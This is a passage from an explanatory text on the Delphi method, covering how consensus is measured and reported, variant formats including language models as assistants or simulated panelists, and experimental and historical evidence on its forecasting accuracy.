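*Exploring areas of consensus and conflict around values underpinning public involvement* (Snape, Kirkham and colleagues, 2014) examines why people think patients and other members of the public should help plan and run health research. Because critics had said that Delphi studies force consensus, the researchers set thresholds for recognising agreement but did not push the panel towards it. Of the 740 people they invited, 318 answered the first round and 231 the second. Panelists could explain their views, and the feedback showed how each type of panelist had answered. The second round returned to questions on which these groups had differed by more than ten percentage points.

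More than 70% of the panel agreed that research is more ethical when the public is involved at every stage, but agreement differed between groups. 94% of the members of the public agreed, compared with 67% of clinical academics and 59% of non-clinical academics. On their own, the non-clinical academics would have missed even the study's lower threshold of 60%. A study that reported only the overall figure would have counted the item as settled.

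The overall figure therefore depended on who was on the panel. If each group's opinions stayed the same, agreement would be 66% on a panel of one-fifth public and four-fifths non-clinical academics, and 77% on an evenly divided panel. A convener could move this item across a 70% or 75% threshold by changing who was invited.

A consensus study might have dropped another question. When asked whether it matters if some groups hold views that others consider biased, 43% of the panel said yes, which is no consensus either way. But 59% of the 39 clinical academics said yes, compared with 29% of the 56 research managers and funders. If these two groups had been chosen in advance, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Because they were the two most extreme of five groups, the probability is somewhat higher, but the difference is still worth following up. In comments that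 helped explain the answers, panelists wrote that everyone is biased to some degree, and that it matters more who has the power to impose a view.

Snape and colleagues acknowledge that their panelists were probably strongly committed to public involvement. People who doubted its value may have ignored the invitation, so researchers could well disagree more than the panel did.

### Who needs a verdict and who needs the split

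Guideline writers have good reason to want agreement. A doctor treating someone with a severe brain injury has to choose a target temperature now, and a guideline that only described three schools of thought would leave the choice to whoever is on duty. *Targeted temperature control following traumatic brain injury* used a panel of 18 members and called a consensus strong if at least 16 agreed and moderate if at least 14 did, so doctors could act on a recommendation and see roughly how many experts supported it. If a panel like this remains divided, "no recommendation" is still useful, because doctors then know that no option they choose departs from an agreed standard. Either way, it takes clinical trials, rather than a vote, to show which temperature saves more lives.

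Planners can often postpone a decision or prepare for several outcomes, so they need a verdict less and gain more from knowing that experts disagree. If shopkeepers expect the road charge to cut their sales by 30% and the bus operator expects no loss, the council can start recording sales before the charge begins. A median of 15% would not suggest this step. Marvin Adelson and Samuel Aroni argued in 1975, in a passage that Birko and colleagues quote, that disagreement shows where trouble may be coming and where planners need more information.

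Birko and colleagues also quote a claim that topics without consensus may be the ones on which policy can still change things, because experts who agree may be entrenched. That is true only if the experts are undecided. Two camps that have each held their own view for twenty years also lack a consensus, and may be harder to move than a panel that agrees. The convener can tell these cases apart by checking how sure panelists are and whether they changed their answers. *Gadamerian philosophical hermeneutics as a useful methodological framework for the Delphi technique* notes that stable disagreement is informative.

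In *Setting Policy Priorities for Front-of-Pack Health Claims and Symbols*, a study of food labelling in the European Union, the panel reached moderate consensus relatively easily. The researchers thought this might be because they had given everyone the same objective at the start, and they worried that panelists had little incentive to explain their ratings in the third round. If a convener wants to find out whether panelists share an objective, it is better not to give them one at the start.

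According to the td-net toolbox, an online guide to research methods, using a Delphi to find consensus is "not adequate", and the method should clarify both agreement and disagreement, with the arguments behind them. That goes too far for guidelines, which need a verdict, but guideline writers can publish the arguments too with little extra work, because the panel has usually written them already.

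### Reporting the result

Whatever the agreement is for, readers need enough detail to judge it. Take the twelve panelists who rated the importance of adding buses before a road charge. Suppose that the three with low ratings argued that the existing buses run half empty, and that some of the others replied that they are full at rush hour. The convener could write:

"Nine of the twelve panelists rated extra buses 7 or higher for importance. The other three rated them 2 or 3, saying the existing buses run half empty. Some of the nine replied that the buses are full at rush hour. The panel did not see passenger counts."

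This takes four sentences and refers the council to the passenger counts. "Experts agree that the city must add buses first" is shorter, but it leaves out the three dissenters and presents a rating of importance as an instruction.

For a full report, the convener should:

- show how many panelists gave each answer, in the first round as well as the last
- give the minority's reasons as fully as the majority's, along with any reply, and include the reasons of people who later dropped out
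- describe the camps by what they believe, and say whether they match professions or interests, unless a group is so small that this would identify its members
- state how the panel was chosen, especially if the convener recruited people because they disagreed

The conclusion should report what the panelists believed, for example "the panel's median forecast is 2031". Writing "the charge will start in 2031" would make a claim about the city rather than about the study.

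## Changing the format: meetings, continuous rounds and language models

Some conveners have changed the Delphi format, in each case solving a practical problem by giving up part of the classical method. Ng and colleagues replaced their second questionnaire with a meeting in Berlin, which gave up anonymity so that participants could talk to each other. Others have dropped separate rounds, and a few have replaced the panelists with language models, the software behind chatbots.

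| Format | What it gives up | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method | Anonymity during a meeting | Panelists can question one another |
| Wideband Delphi | Anonymity during team discussions | The team can settle what a task includes |
| ExpertLens | Some of the convener's control over feedback | Discussion without travel or names |
| Real-time Delphi | Separate rounds, and identical feedback for everyone | Speed |
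| Language model as assistant | Some of the convener's own reading of the comments | Possibly less work |
| Language models as panelists | The experts | Low cost and easy repetition |

### Talking between ratings

The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, whose disagreement rule can detect a split panel, puts a meeting between two sets of ratings. Khodyakov and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The convener reviews the published evidence and lists the cases to rate, such as a certain operation for patients with certain symptoms.
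2. Between 9 and 18 experts read the review and independently rate how appropriate the treatment is in each case, from 1 to 9.
3. Each panelist receives a report with the distribution of ratings, their own ratings and whether the panel agreed.
4. The panelists meet for one or two days. A moderator leads a discussion of the cases on which they failed to agree, and they rate these again.
5. Some panels then rate how necessary the appropriate treatments are, since a treatment can be reasonable without being one that doctors must offer.

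Suppose a surgeon rates an operation 8 and a family doctor rates it 3. In a meeting, they may discover within a minute that only the surgeon was thinking of patients who had already tried physiotherapy. By questionnaire, this could take weeks. But in a meeting the family doctor may simply defer to the surgeon, which anonymity was meant to prevent. Having panelists write their second ratings privately helps, because someone who gave way in the discussion can still put down a 3. The convener can compare ratings from before and after the meeting to see how much they changed, but few such ratings have a known right answer against which to judge whether they improved.

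Barry Boehm and John Farquhar developed Wideband Delphi in the 1970s, and software teams use it to estimate how much work a project will take. They called it "wideband" because participants communicate more than in the original method. A coordinator gives each expert a specification of the project and holds a meeting to discuss it. The experts then fill in estimate forms anonymously, and the coordinator circulates a summary. At the next meeting they discuss the points where their estimates differ most, then fill in new forms. The group repeats these steps as often as necessary.

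For example, four programmers might estimate that a task will take 5, 6, 8 and 20 days. The discussion could reveal that the fourth programmer had included the transfer of old customer records. The team then has to decide whether the transfer is part of the task, which they could not have settled by taking the median. A later version, for teams of three to seven, begins by dividing the project into tasks that each member estimates alone. The team then revises the estimates together until nobody wants to change an estimate or everyone accepts the range.

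In a team this small, colleagues can often guess who wrote which estimate, so the forms offer limited protection to someone who contradicts the boss. Continuing until everyone accepts the range also puts pressure on the last dissenter. But Wideband Delphi gives its experts feedback that people who forecast decades ahead rarely receive, because when the project ends, the team can compare its estimates with the days it actually spent.

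ExpertLens, RAND's online platform, is meant to combine discussion with anonymity. In an optional first round, panelists suggest ideas. They then answer the questions, see how their answers compare with the group's, and discuss the differences on a moderated message board before answering again. They don't need to be online at the same time, and the board at least partly hides their names. Panelists can question one another, as in a meeting, so the convener no longer decides everything they read. A few people who post constantly can dominate the board even if they are anonymous, so the moderator should check how many panelists are contributing. Khodyakov and colleagues value the platform's speed, but they work at RAND and don't report a test of whether the discussion makes answers more accurate.

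### Feedback without rounds

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a small software company to find a faster way of collecting judgements for tactical decisions. Gordon and the company's head, Adam Pease, published the result in 2006 as real-time Delphi. Panelists can log in to a website at any time during a set period. After answering a question, they see the group's current median and interquartile range, and can open a window showing other people's reasons. The software marks answers that are far from the group's and prompts the panelist to explain them. Panelists can return and change their answers as often as they like, and the software recalculates the feedback each time. The convener closes the site when the period ends or when there are enough answers.

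A group with laptops in one room might finish in 20 minutes, while a panel spread around the world could take weeks. In either case, panelists don't have to wait for the convener to summarise a round. But the convener can't merge or reword the reasons before others read them, and the panelists no longer all respond to the same summary.

The example of the nine experts who estimated how long a city would need to get its cameras working illustrates the difference. Suppose they now log in one after another and give the same first answers, in the order below.

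| Order of arrival | First answer (months) | Median shown after answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 20 |
| 2nd | 40 | 30 |
| 3rd | 15 | 20 |
| 4th | 8 | 17.5 |
| 5th | 12 | 15 |
| 6th | 4 | 13.5 |
| 7th | 10 | 12 |
| 8th | 6 | 11 |
| 9th | 9 | 10 |

In the round-based version, the expert who answered 8 kept that answer because it was close to the median of 10. Here the same expert sees a median of 17.5 and might move to 12. If nobody else changes, the final median is 12 instead of 10, only because the pessimists logged in first. The fourth expert might return later and notice that the median has fallen, but the procedure doesn't require a second visit.

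The first panelists to answer have nobody to compare themselves with. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, they must either wait until enough others have answered or see a simulated group response. Simulated feedback is risky, since the transport planning students moved towards a false mean. It seems better to show no feedback until, say, ten people have answered, and then ask those ten to return. The convener should also ask all panelists for an answer before showing them any feedback, and save it. These first answers can serve as the simple pooling baseline, and comparing early and late arrivals can show whether the order mattered.

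According to Khodyakov and colleagues, Gnatzy and colleagues (2011) found that real-time and conventional Delphis give similar results. Khodyakov and colleagues add that the real-time form may reduce dropout and the burden on panelists. However, similar results do not show that either form is accurate, and similarity on average across many questions could hide a few on which early answers steered the panel.

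### Language models as assistants

Sorting and summarising comments is slow work, as the air travel team found. ExpertLens already includes software that searches panelists' comments for the reasons they agree or disagree. A language model can also draft the summary or rewrite a statement that panelists criticised.

Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, tested AI-assisted rewriting of statements. They randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25, which rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% of panelists agreed with it. People revised the failed statements for one panel. For the other, software picked out references in the panelists' comments, summarised documents, retrieved relevant passages and drafted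 a new version, with a log linking each change to a comment or source. Two researchers checked every draft before the panel saw it.

| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the first round | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Passed in the second round | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
| Failed statements that later passed | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The last row assumes that no statement went from passing to failing. The proportions of failed statements rescued were almost equal, although Nello and colleagues conclude that the software rescued a greater proportion. The software rescued more statements because more of them had failed. The reviewers made only four small edits to its drafts, so the drafts were usable. The researchers did not measure time or cost, so it is unknown whether the drafts saved any work.

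The panels already differed widely in the first round, before anyone had revised an answer. One passed 71% of the statements and the other 46%, even though the researchers had assigned panelists at random. That gap is larger than the difference at the end. It shows how much a consensus figure can depend on which 25 people answer, and it makes any comparison between two single panels uncertain.

A higher pass rate also doesn't prove that a statement has improved, since a model can make a statement easier to accept by making it vaguer. The convener should therefore compare the old and new wording and check that the new version still makes a claim someone could reject. When the model writes a summary, it can list the reference number of each original comment behind each point. A second person can then look for comments that aren't listed under any point.

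### Language models as panelists

In a simulated panel, the convener typically gives a model a description of an expert, asks for an answer and a reason, and repeats this with other descriptions. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) also gave the convener's job to a model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used 50 copies of one small model, GPT-4o-mini, as a panel of "virtual experts" in 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst.

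Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, kept human panelists and added one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first asked the model to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert panels and guidelines, using only public evidence from before each publication. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions (95%) in the results section, but 84% of 32 in the discussion. Telling the model to ignore later sources also cannot remove anything it learned about the published conclusions in training.

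In the second phase, the model and six sleep specialists rated 20 statements about insomnia. The model was on the same side as most of the specialists on 19. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping pills, which the model endorsed without the specialists' caution about prescribing limits and the lack of long-term data. The specialists often gave reasons based on experience or practicality, but the model never did.

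In the third phase, panels of six senior experts and the model answered questions about endurance and strength training. Speed and Metwally report consensus on 132 of 143 endurance items and on more than 90% of the strength items. But these figures include "conditional consensus", where ratings varied but the written reasons could be reconciled. Of the 159 strength items, 94 were of this kind and only 60 met the stricter standard of 75% agreement with shared reasons. A single facilitator made these judgements and also decided how closely the model matched the experts. The second and third phases had only one round, so they did not test how people or models respond to feedback. Google funded the study and employed both authors.

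Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, replaced the expert panel with language models. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology that 24 experts had already answered. Each model answered every question five times at each of three settings for randomness. The experts had reached consensus on 78% of the questions, and the models did so on 83% to 100%. Llama 3 reached 100% at the setting with the least randomness, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, but its ratings at that setting differed significantly from the experts' on 46% of the questions. The researchers warn that high agreement between runs reflects a model's internal consistency and isn't evidence that its answers are valid.

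The most careful of these studies, *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), gave five expert descriptions to each of several models and tested the panels partly on questions with known answers. The panels had to predict how often an AI system would succeed at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other systems. The two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply predicting the mean of the other systems. This is good evidence that models can estimate such quantities, but it isn't evidence for the Delphi procedure, because these panels answered only once.

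Lorenz and Fritz then used language models in two rounds to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In the study of the risk that AI would help people to write malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. In the study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, the models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm.

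The third study asked how much ransomware victims would pay, counting only those who pay. The briefing gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five simulated panelists on each model multiplied the two, which gives $165,000, the average over all victims. Once the researchers stated the question more clearly, the estimates came much closer to the experts'. A convener could use a model in this way to check for ambiguous questions before recruiting anyone.

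### Why fifty runs are not fifty experts

In the ransomware study, changing the expert description affected the first answers less than changing the model did. Answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between descriptions on one model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same description. Feedback cut the first difference to 0.5 points but the second only to 4.4. The members of each simulated panel came to agree with one another, but the two panels stayed almost as far apart as before. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

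A model that is told to answer as an economist and then as an engineer still draws on the same training. If it has learned a wrong figure, both answers are likely to contain the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), using 529 estimation questions and 2.5 million answers from 15 models. Across all the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model typically correlated at 0.906. By the formula for pooled errors, 30 such answers are equivalent to 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent ones. Human experts are not fully independent either, but if their errors correlated at 0.3, 30 experts would be equivalent to about three independent ones.

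Averaging 30 answers from copies of the same model reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies see one another's answers and revise their own, much as in a Delphi. After three rounds, the spread within groups of five had fallen by 93%, but their shared error was essentially unchanged. Copies that revised without seeing other answers improved at least as much. The experiment used fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the figures may differ for the strongest models.

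Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, even if most of them shared an error. Even so, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the first set. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

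### A fair test against a human panel

Most of these studies measure how closely models agree with experts or with themselves. To find out whether a simulated panel could replace a human one, researchers would need to meet several conditions:

1. Use questions whose answers became known only after the models' training ended, and block access to later sources. Pantanowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen the published results of the human study.
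2. Give people and models the same briefing, wording, answer scale, number of rounds and type of feedback.
3. Score both against the truth. Nello and colleagues describe one such test, of a simulated panel called DeLLMphi, which closed about a quarter of the gap between ordinary forecasters and the most accurate ones.
4. Where no truth is available, recruit two human panels to show how far experts differ among themselves. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models matched six security experts poorly, but the experts' own answers were widely scattered too.
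5. Compare the simulated panel with one answer from the best model, with an average of first answers, and with models that revise alone. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the rounds contributed anything.
6. Treat the questions, and not the runs, as the sample. Running a model 1,000 times on ten questions still tests it on only ten questions.
7. Handle silence and missing answers in the same way for both.

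The last condition can change a result considerably. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each participant's starting answer to a model, which then discussed the puzzle in that person's place. Full agreement was reached by 24% of the human groups if Shao carried forward the last answers of people who never spoke, and by 57% if only active members counted. The models almost always spoke, so the fair comparison is with the 45 groups in which every person spoke too. This comparison reduced the gap but did not remove it, as 51% of these human groups agreed fully, compared with 85% of the model groups in ordinary chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

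Shao also replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words. In reasoning mode, 99% of the model groups still agreed on an answer, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong one. Until simulated panels pass a test that meets these conditions, a convener who wants a model's opinion should count all its runs as one panelist and report its answer separately from the human median.

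## Checking accuracy: experiments and the record of long-range forecasts

Human panels need testing as much as simulated ones do. A convener who wants an accurate answer has to know whether a Delphi is more accurate than an ordinary meeting or than simply pooling the answers to a single questionnaire. Researchers have run experiments in which groups use different methods to answer checkable questions, and have compared old forecasts with what later happened.

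### Questionnaires against discussion

In one of the 1968 experiments at RAND, Dalkey divided ten graduate students into two groups of five and gave them 20 almanac questions. One group discussed ten of the questions and answered the other ten by questionnaire, in separate cubicles, over four rounds. For the other group, the two sets of questions were swapped.

The discussions were better organised than most committee meetings. Each group chose a leader at random, listed everything its members knew that might help, worked out several ways of reaching an estimate, judged how reliable each was and then tried to agree on an answer. The groups agreed on 19 of the 20 answers.

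The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answer on 7. If the two methods were equally likely to be closer, the questionnaire median would still be closer on at least 13 of the 20 questions about 13% of the time, so this is weak evidence that questionnaires are more accurate. An analysis of variance found no significant difference, although a test that compared ranks favoured the questionnaires.

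Dalkey's second experiment tried both methods on the same 23 people. After they saw the group's median and quartiles, the median of their new answers was more accurate on 8 of 20 questions and less accurate on 4. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and estimated again, which improved the median on 9 questions and made it worse on 8. The final medians were better than the first-round medians on 11 questions and worse on 9, a smaller net gain than before the discussion. Dalkey inferred that the group would have done better without talking. But nobody answered a third questionnaire instead of talking, so the experiment could not show whether another round of feedback would have worked better than the discussion.

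Dalkey also described a study by Campbell, who asked graduate students to make short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. Some used Delphi, while others could use any method they liked and talk freely. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 indices and less accurate for 2. If the results for the indices were independent, Delphi would have a lead this large by chance less than 1% of the time. But economic indices tend to rise and fall together, so a team that correctly expects a boom can get many of them right.

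Campbell then brought the teams together to discuss four or five of the indices. Discussion worsened the two Delphi teams' answers in 7 of 9 cases but improved the other teams' answers in 6 of 9. The Delphi teams may have had less left to learn from one another, though nine cases are too few to be sure.

### Bank employees in Kiel

The students in these experiments were mostly guessing, but Brockhoff, in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, used people who knew the subject. They were 32 bank employees in Kiel, Germany, who in 1973 answered questions about finance, share prices and foreign trade. Half of the questions concerned facts from about six months earlier, and half asked for forecasts, mostly no more than six months ahead. For example, participants estimated what a share in the power company RWE had cost six months earlier and forecast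 its price six months ahead.

The employees first took part in Delphi groups of 5 to 11 people, using computer terminals, and later in discussion groups of 4 to 10. The table shows the typical error as a share of the correct answer, so 0.127 means the answer was off by about 12.7%. The starting figures are averages over Brockhoff's four groups of each kind.

| | Facts | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, first round | 0.192 | 0.247 |
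| Delphi, third round | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| Discussion, individual answers beforehand | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Discussion, group answer | 0.167 | 0.162 |

The Delphi groups were more accurate on factual questions, while the discussion groups were more accurate on forecasts, and Brockhoff concluded that the results cast doubt on the method's efficiency. But the discussion groups' forecasts were already much better than the Delphi groups' before anyone spoke, and discussion made them worse. The Delphi groups started further from the truth but improved on both kinds of question. Brockhoff drew each group's questions at random, so the discussion groups may have had easier forecasting questions. As he warned, the starting figures for the two formats are only roughly comparable, but the changes within each format were in the same direction as in Dalkey's first experiment.

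The discussion groups also showed some of the faults that Dalkey had found in committees. Two of the ten members of the largest group never expressed an opinion, and participants occasionally cited their years in banking to settle an argument. People with longer experience tended to rate themselves higher, but those who rated themselves highest were not reliably the most accurate.

Brockhoff ran five rounds and found that the Delphi groups had usually given their best answers by the third. The Delphi sessions took 200 to 240 minutes, compared with 140 to 200 for the discussions, partly because people write more slowly than they speak and had to wait for the computer.

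### Counting wins across studies

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, tallied the results of experiments on Delphi's accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than simple pooling in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and tied in 2. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion in 5 studies, less accurate in 1 and tied in 2. It showed no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

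The first count is hard to explain by chance. If each method were equally likely to win, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 decided studies less than 1% of the time. The second count is much weaker evidence, since at least 5 wins out of 6 would happen by chance about 11% of the time. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) left out two papers that had not tested numerical estimates, which reduced Delphi's lead over discussion to 3 to 1. A lead at least that large would happen by chance nearly a third of the time.

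Counting wins also ignores the size of each win or loss. If Delphi cut the error by 1% in each of 12 studies and raised it by 20% in each of 2, it would win 12 to 2 and still do worse on average. Studies in which feedback made no difference may also have been harder to publish, which would make the count more favourable to Delphi than a count of all the experiments, published and unpublished.

Rowe and Wright's main reservation was that the Delphis in these experiments differed from the original method. The researchers often did not control how much the panelists knew or what kind of feedback they received. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), Best found in a 1974 experiment that a Delphi group given both statistics and reasons was more accurate than one given statistics alone. Rowe and Wright therefore thought that a well-run Delphi might do better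 than the laboratory versions.

That is plausible, but counting these experiments cannot confirm it. Real experts can give better reasons than students, but they may also have more errors in common, so feedback can correct less. Reviewers also cannot easily tell good Delphis from poor ones. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied Rowe and Wright's review, describes validation studies as too few and says they often omit the relevant conditions.

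Results from almanac questions may also not apply to forecasts. Dalkey thought they did, because people's answers to the two kinds of question had similar distributions and converged in a similar way after feedback, though he wanted more controlled tests. But when Brockhoff ranked the members of each Delphi group by their accuracy on facts and again by their accuracy on forecasts, the correlation between the two rankings was negative in three of the four groups and only 0.36 in the other. Almanac questions may therefore test different abilities from those a forecasting panel needs.

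### Delphi against other structured methods

The closest alternative to Delphi is the nominal group technique, in which people write down estimates, discuss them in person and then write final estimates privately. Like the RAND/UCLA method, it lets panelists question one another without announcing their final answers. Graefe and Armstrong mention one earlier study in which the nominal group technique was more accurate than Delphi and two that found no difference.

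To compare four methods directly, Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, 11 for each method. Most groups had four to six members. The groups answered ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it had been 4.1% in 1900. The Delphi groups had two rounds, and between rounds they saw everyone's estimates, uncertainty ranges and comments.

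| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group technique | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

Delphi's average error was 22% lower than that of the meetings, but the overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than the meetings on two questions and significantly less accurate on none.

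Only Delphi was significantly more accurate overall than simple pooling of the same people's first estimates. This advantage may not come entirely from the feedback, because Graefe and Armstrong used the mean of the first estimates but the median of the final ones. They would have needed to compare medians with medians to measure the effect of the feedback alone.

The task also gave the structured methods little opportunity to outperform meetings. The students all had much the same general knowledge, and there was no boss present whom they might hesitate to contradict. Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse in an organisation with a hierarchy, and structured methods to help more when each person knows something different. These expectations match the reasons for choosing a Delphi, but the experiment did not test them.

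The students' opinions of the methods did not match the accuracy figures. They generally rated the nominal groups and ordinary meetings above Delphi for cooperation and satisfaction. Yet the Delphi participants were the most confident in their group's answers, despite reporting the most disagreement. Those in ordinary meetings were the least confident.

A group can also discuss the question and then let one member decide. *Improving deliberation*, by Collins, describes an experiment by Sniezek in which groups that chose such a "dictator" reduced their error by 7.5%, compared with 2.3% for Delphi groups and 0.8% for groups that had to reach consensus. The groups seemed to pick their most accurate member well, but after the discussion the dictators moved towards the group's average, which raised their own error by 8.5%. The groups were small, and Sniezek cautioned that the results might not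 apply elsewhere.

Prediction markets and Delphi also did equally well on long-term forecasts in a field experiment in Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*. On present evidence, a convener who can easily bring people together has little reason to expect a Delphi to be more accurate than a nominal group. Practical considerations, such as travel, panel size and whether people would speak freely in a meeting, are a better basis for the choice.

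Rowe and Wright wanted researchers to study how people's judgements change within a group, and Bolger, Rowe and colleagues later studied this in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (2023).

### What RAND's panels expected in 1964

In RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked about the next fifty years in six areas: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants, and the outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Each of the six panels received four questionnaires, about two months apart. On average, 14 or 15 people per panel replied each time.

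In the first questionnaire, the conveners asked the science panel to list inventions and discoveries that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. This produced 49 items. In the second, panelists gave the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. From these answers, the conveners worked out the year by which each panelist gave the item an even chance of arriving, and took the median of those years. They judged that the panel more or less agreed on 10 items and chose 17 of the other 39 for further questions. In the third and fourth questionnaires, they collected and shared the dissenters' reasons, much as in the procedure Helmer described in 1967.

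Some forecast dates changed a lot between rounds. The panel's median date for the widespread use of drugs that change personality fell from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, although a minority argued that research had barely begun and that hostile public reactions would cause delays. Gordon and Helmer could not say how much of such changes came from the arguments, because they had also reworded questions and the membership of the panels had changed.

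For the repeated questions, the last interquartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. It was also about as wide as the expected time until the event. For example, an event that the panel expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, typically had quartiles of 1988 and 2024.

The table compares some of the final medians with what happened.

| Forecast | Median date (quartiles) | What happened |
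|---|---|---|
| A global system of communication satellites | 1968 (1967–1970) | Intelsat satellites covered the globe in 1969 |
| Birth control by pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 (1970–1983) | The pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | Forecasts improved gradually, and the item did not define "reliable" |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion power station existed by 2000 |
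| A machine that understands an IQ test and scores above 150 | 1990 (1984–2000) | Software that could answer such questions in ordinary English arrived in the 2020s |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | It did not arrive |
| Feasible correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | Doctors first tried gene therapy for an inherited disease in 1990 |

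The IQ test is the example Helmer later used to explain the method. Between the last two questionnaires, the median forecast moved from 1995 to 1990 and the interquartile range narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000, so the panel agreed more closely but became less accurate. The conveners also clarified in the last questionnaire that the machine only needed to respond to questions printed in English, so panelists may have chosen earlier dates because the task sounded easier.

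Gordon and Helmer also combined the forecasts into descriptions of the future. They wrote that there would be a permanent base on the Moon in 1984 and that people would have landed on Mars by 2000. The space panel's forecasts for the next 15 years had remarkably narrow ranges, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the space programme's firm timetable. But relying on the same timetable exposed the panelists to the same error. They could agree closely about engineering and still be wrong about what governments would continue to pay for. The last Moon landing took place in 1972, and no base followed.

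The panel on war gave a 10% chance of another major war within ten years. No such war occurred, but that is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, because it would also be the most likely outcome if the true chance had been 1% or 30%. An evaluator needs many forecasts to check probabilities. If a panel gives a 10% chance to each of 100 separate events, about ten should happen.

### Hits and misses without a baseline

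When Gordon looked back at the study, he counted translation by computer, organ transplants, artificial organs, oral contraceptives and more reliable weather forecasts among its successes. He listed fusion power, general immunisation, weather control, the Mars landing and world population as "big misses". Gordon called this a cursory review, and a stricter scorer would challenge several of the successes. The study forecast automatic translating machines by 1984, but good ones became widely available only in the 2010s. The original item specified "reliable" weather forecasts, a harder standard to meet than "more reliable". The contraceptive pill was already on sale in 1964, though the item also required it to be simple and inexpensive.

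The population forecast is easier to score because it was a number. The panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, 65% more than in 1963. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 16% too low.

Extrapolating the current growth rate would have given a better forecast. The panel's figures imply a population of about 3.1 billion in 1963. It was then growing by about 2% a year, somewhat faster than the 1.7% in Brown's example. Growth of 2% a year for 37 years would have given 3.1 × 1.02³⁷, or about 6.5 billion people in 2000, which is about 6% too high. Gordon and Helmer knew that their panel's estimates were lower than an extrapolation would give. They found the panel optimistic, given its doubts about birth control and food distribution, and wondered whether another round or two of examining the reasons would have changed the forecast.

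A success rate means little without a baseline, because someone who predicts that existing technologies will continue to improve can be right most of the time without any special knowledge. A record of final forecasts also can't show whether the repeated rounds improved accuracy. To find out, evaluators would have to score the panel's first-round medians by the same rules and compare the results.

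### Japan's record of its own surveys

Japan has checked its forecasts more systematically. Its government has surveyed experts about the future of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971, looking up to 30 years ahead. According to NISTEP, a government institute for science and technology policy, experts take part in two rounds, judging the importance and feasibility of a list of "topics" and the best way to achieve them. During the fifth survey, the organisers began to check what had happened to the topics in the first.

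The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research organisation, summarised the results for the first five surveys in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). About 20 years after each survey, evaluators had classified its topics as realised, partly realised or not realised.

| Survey | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
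| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

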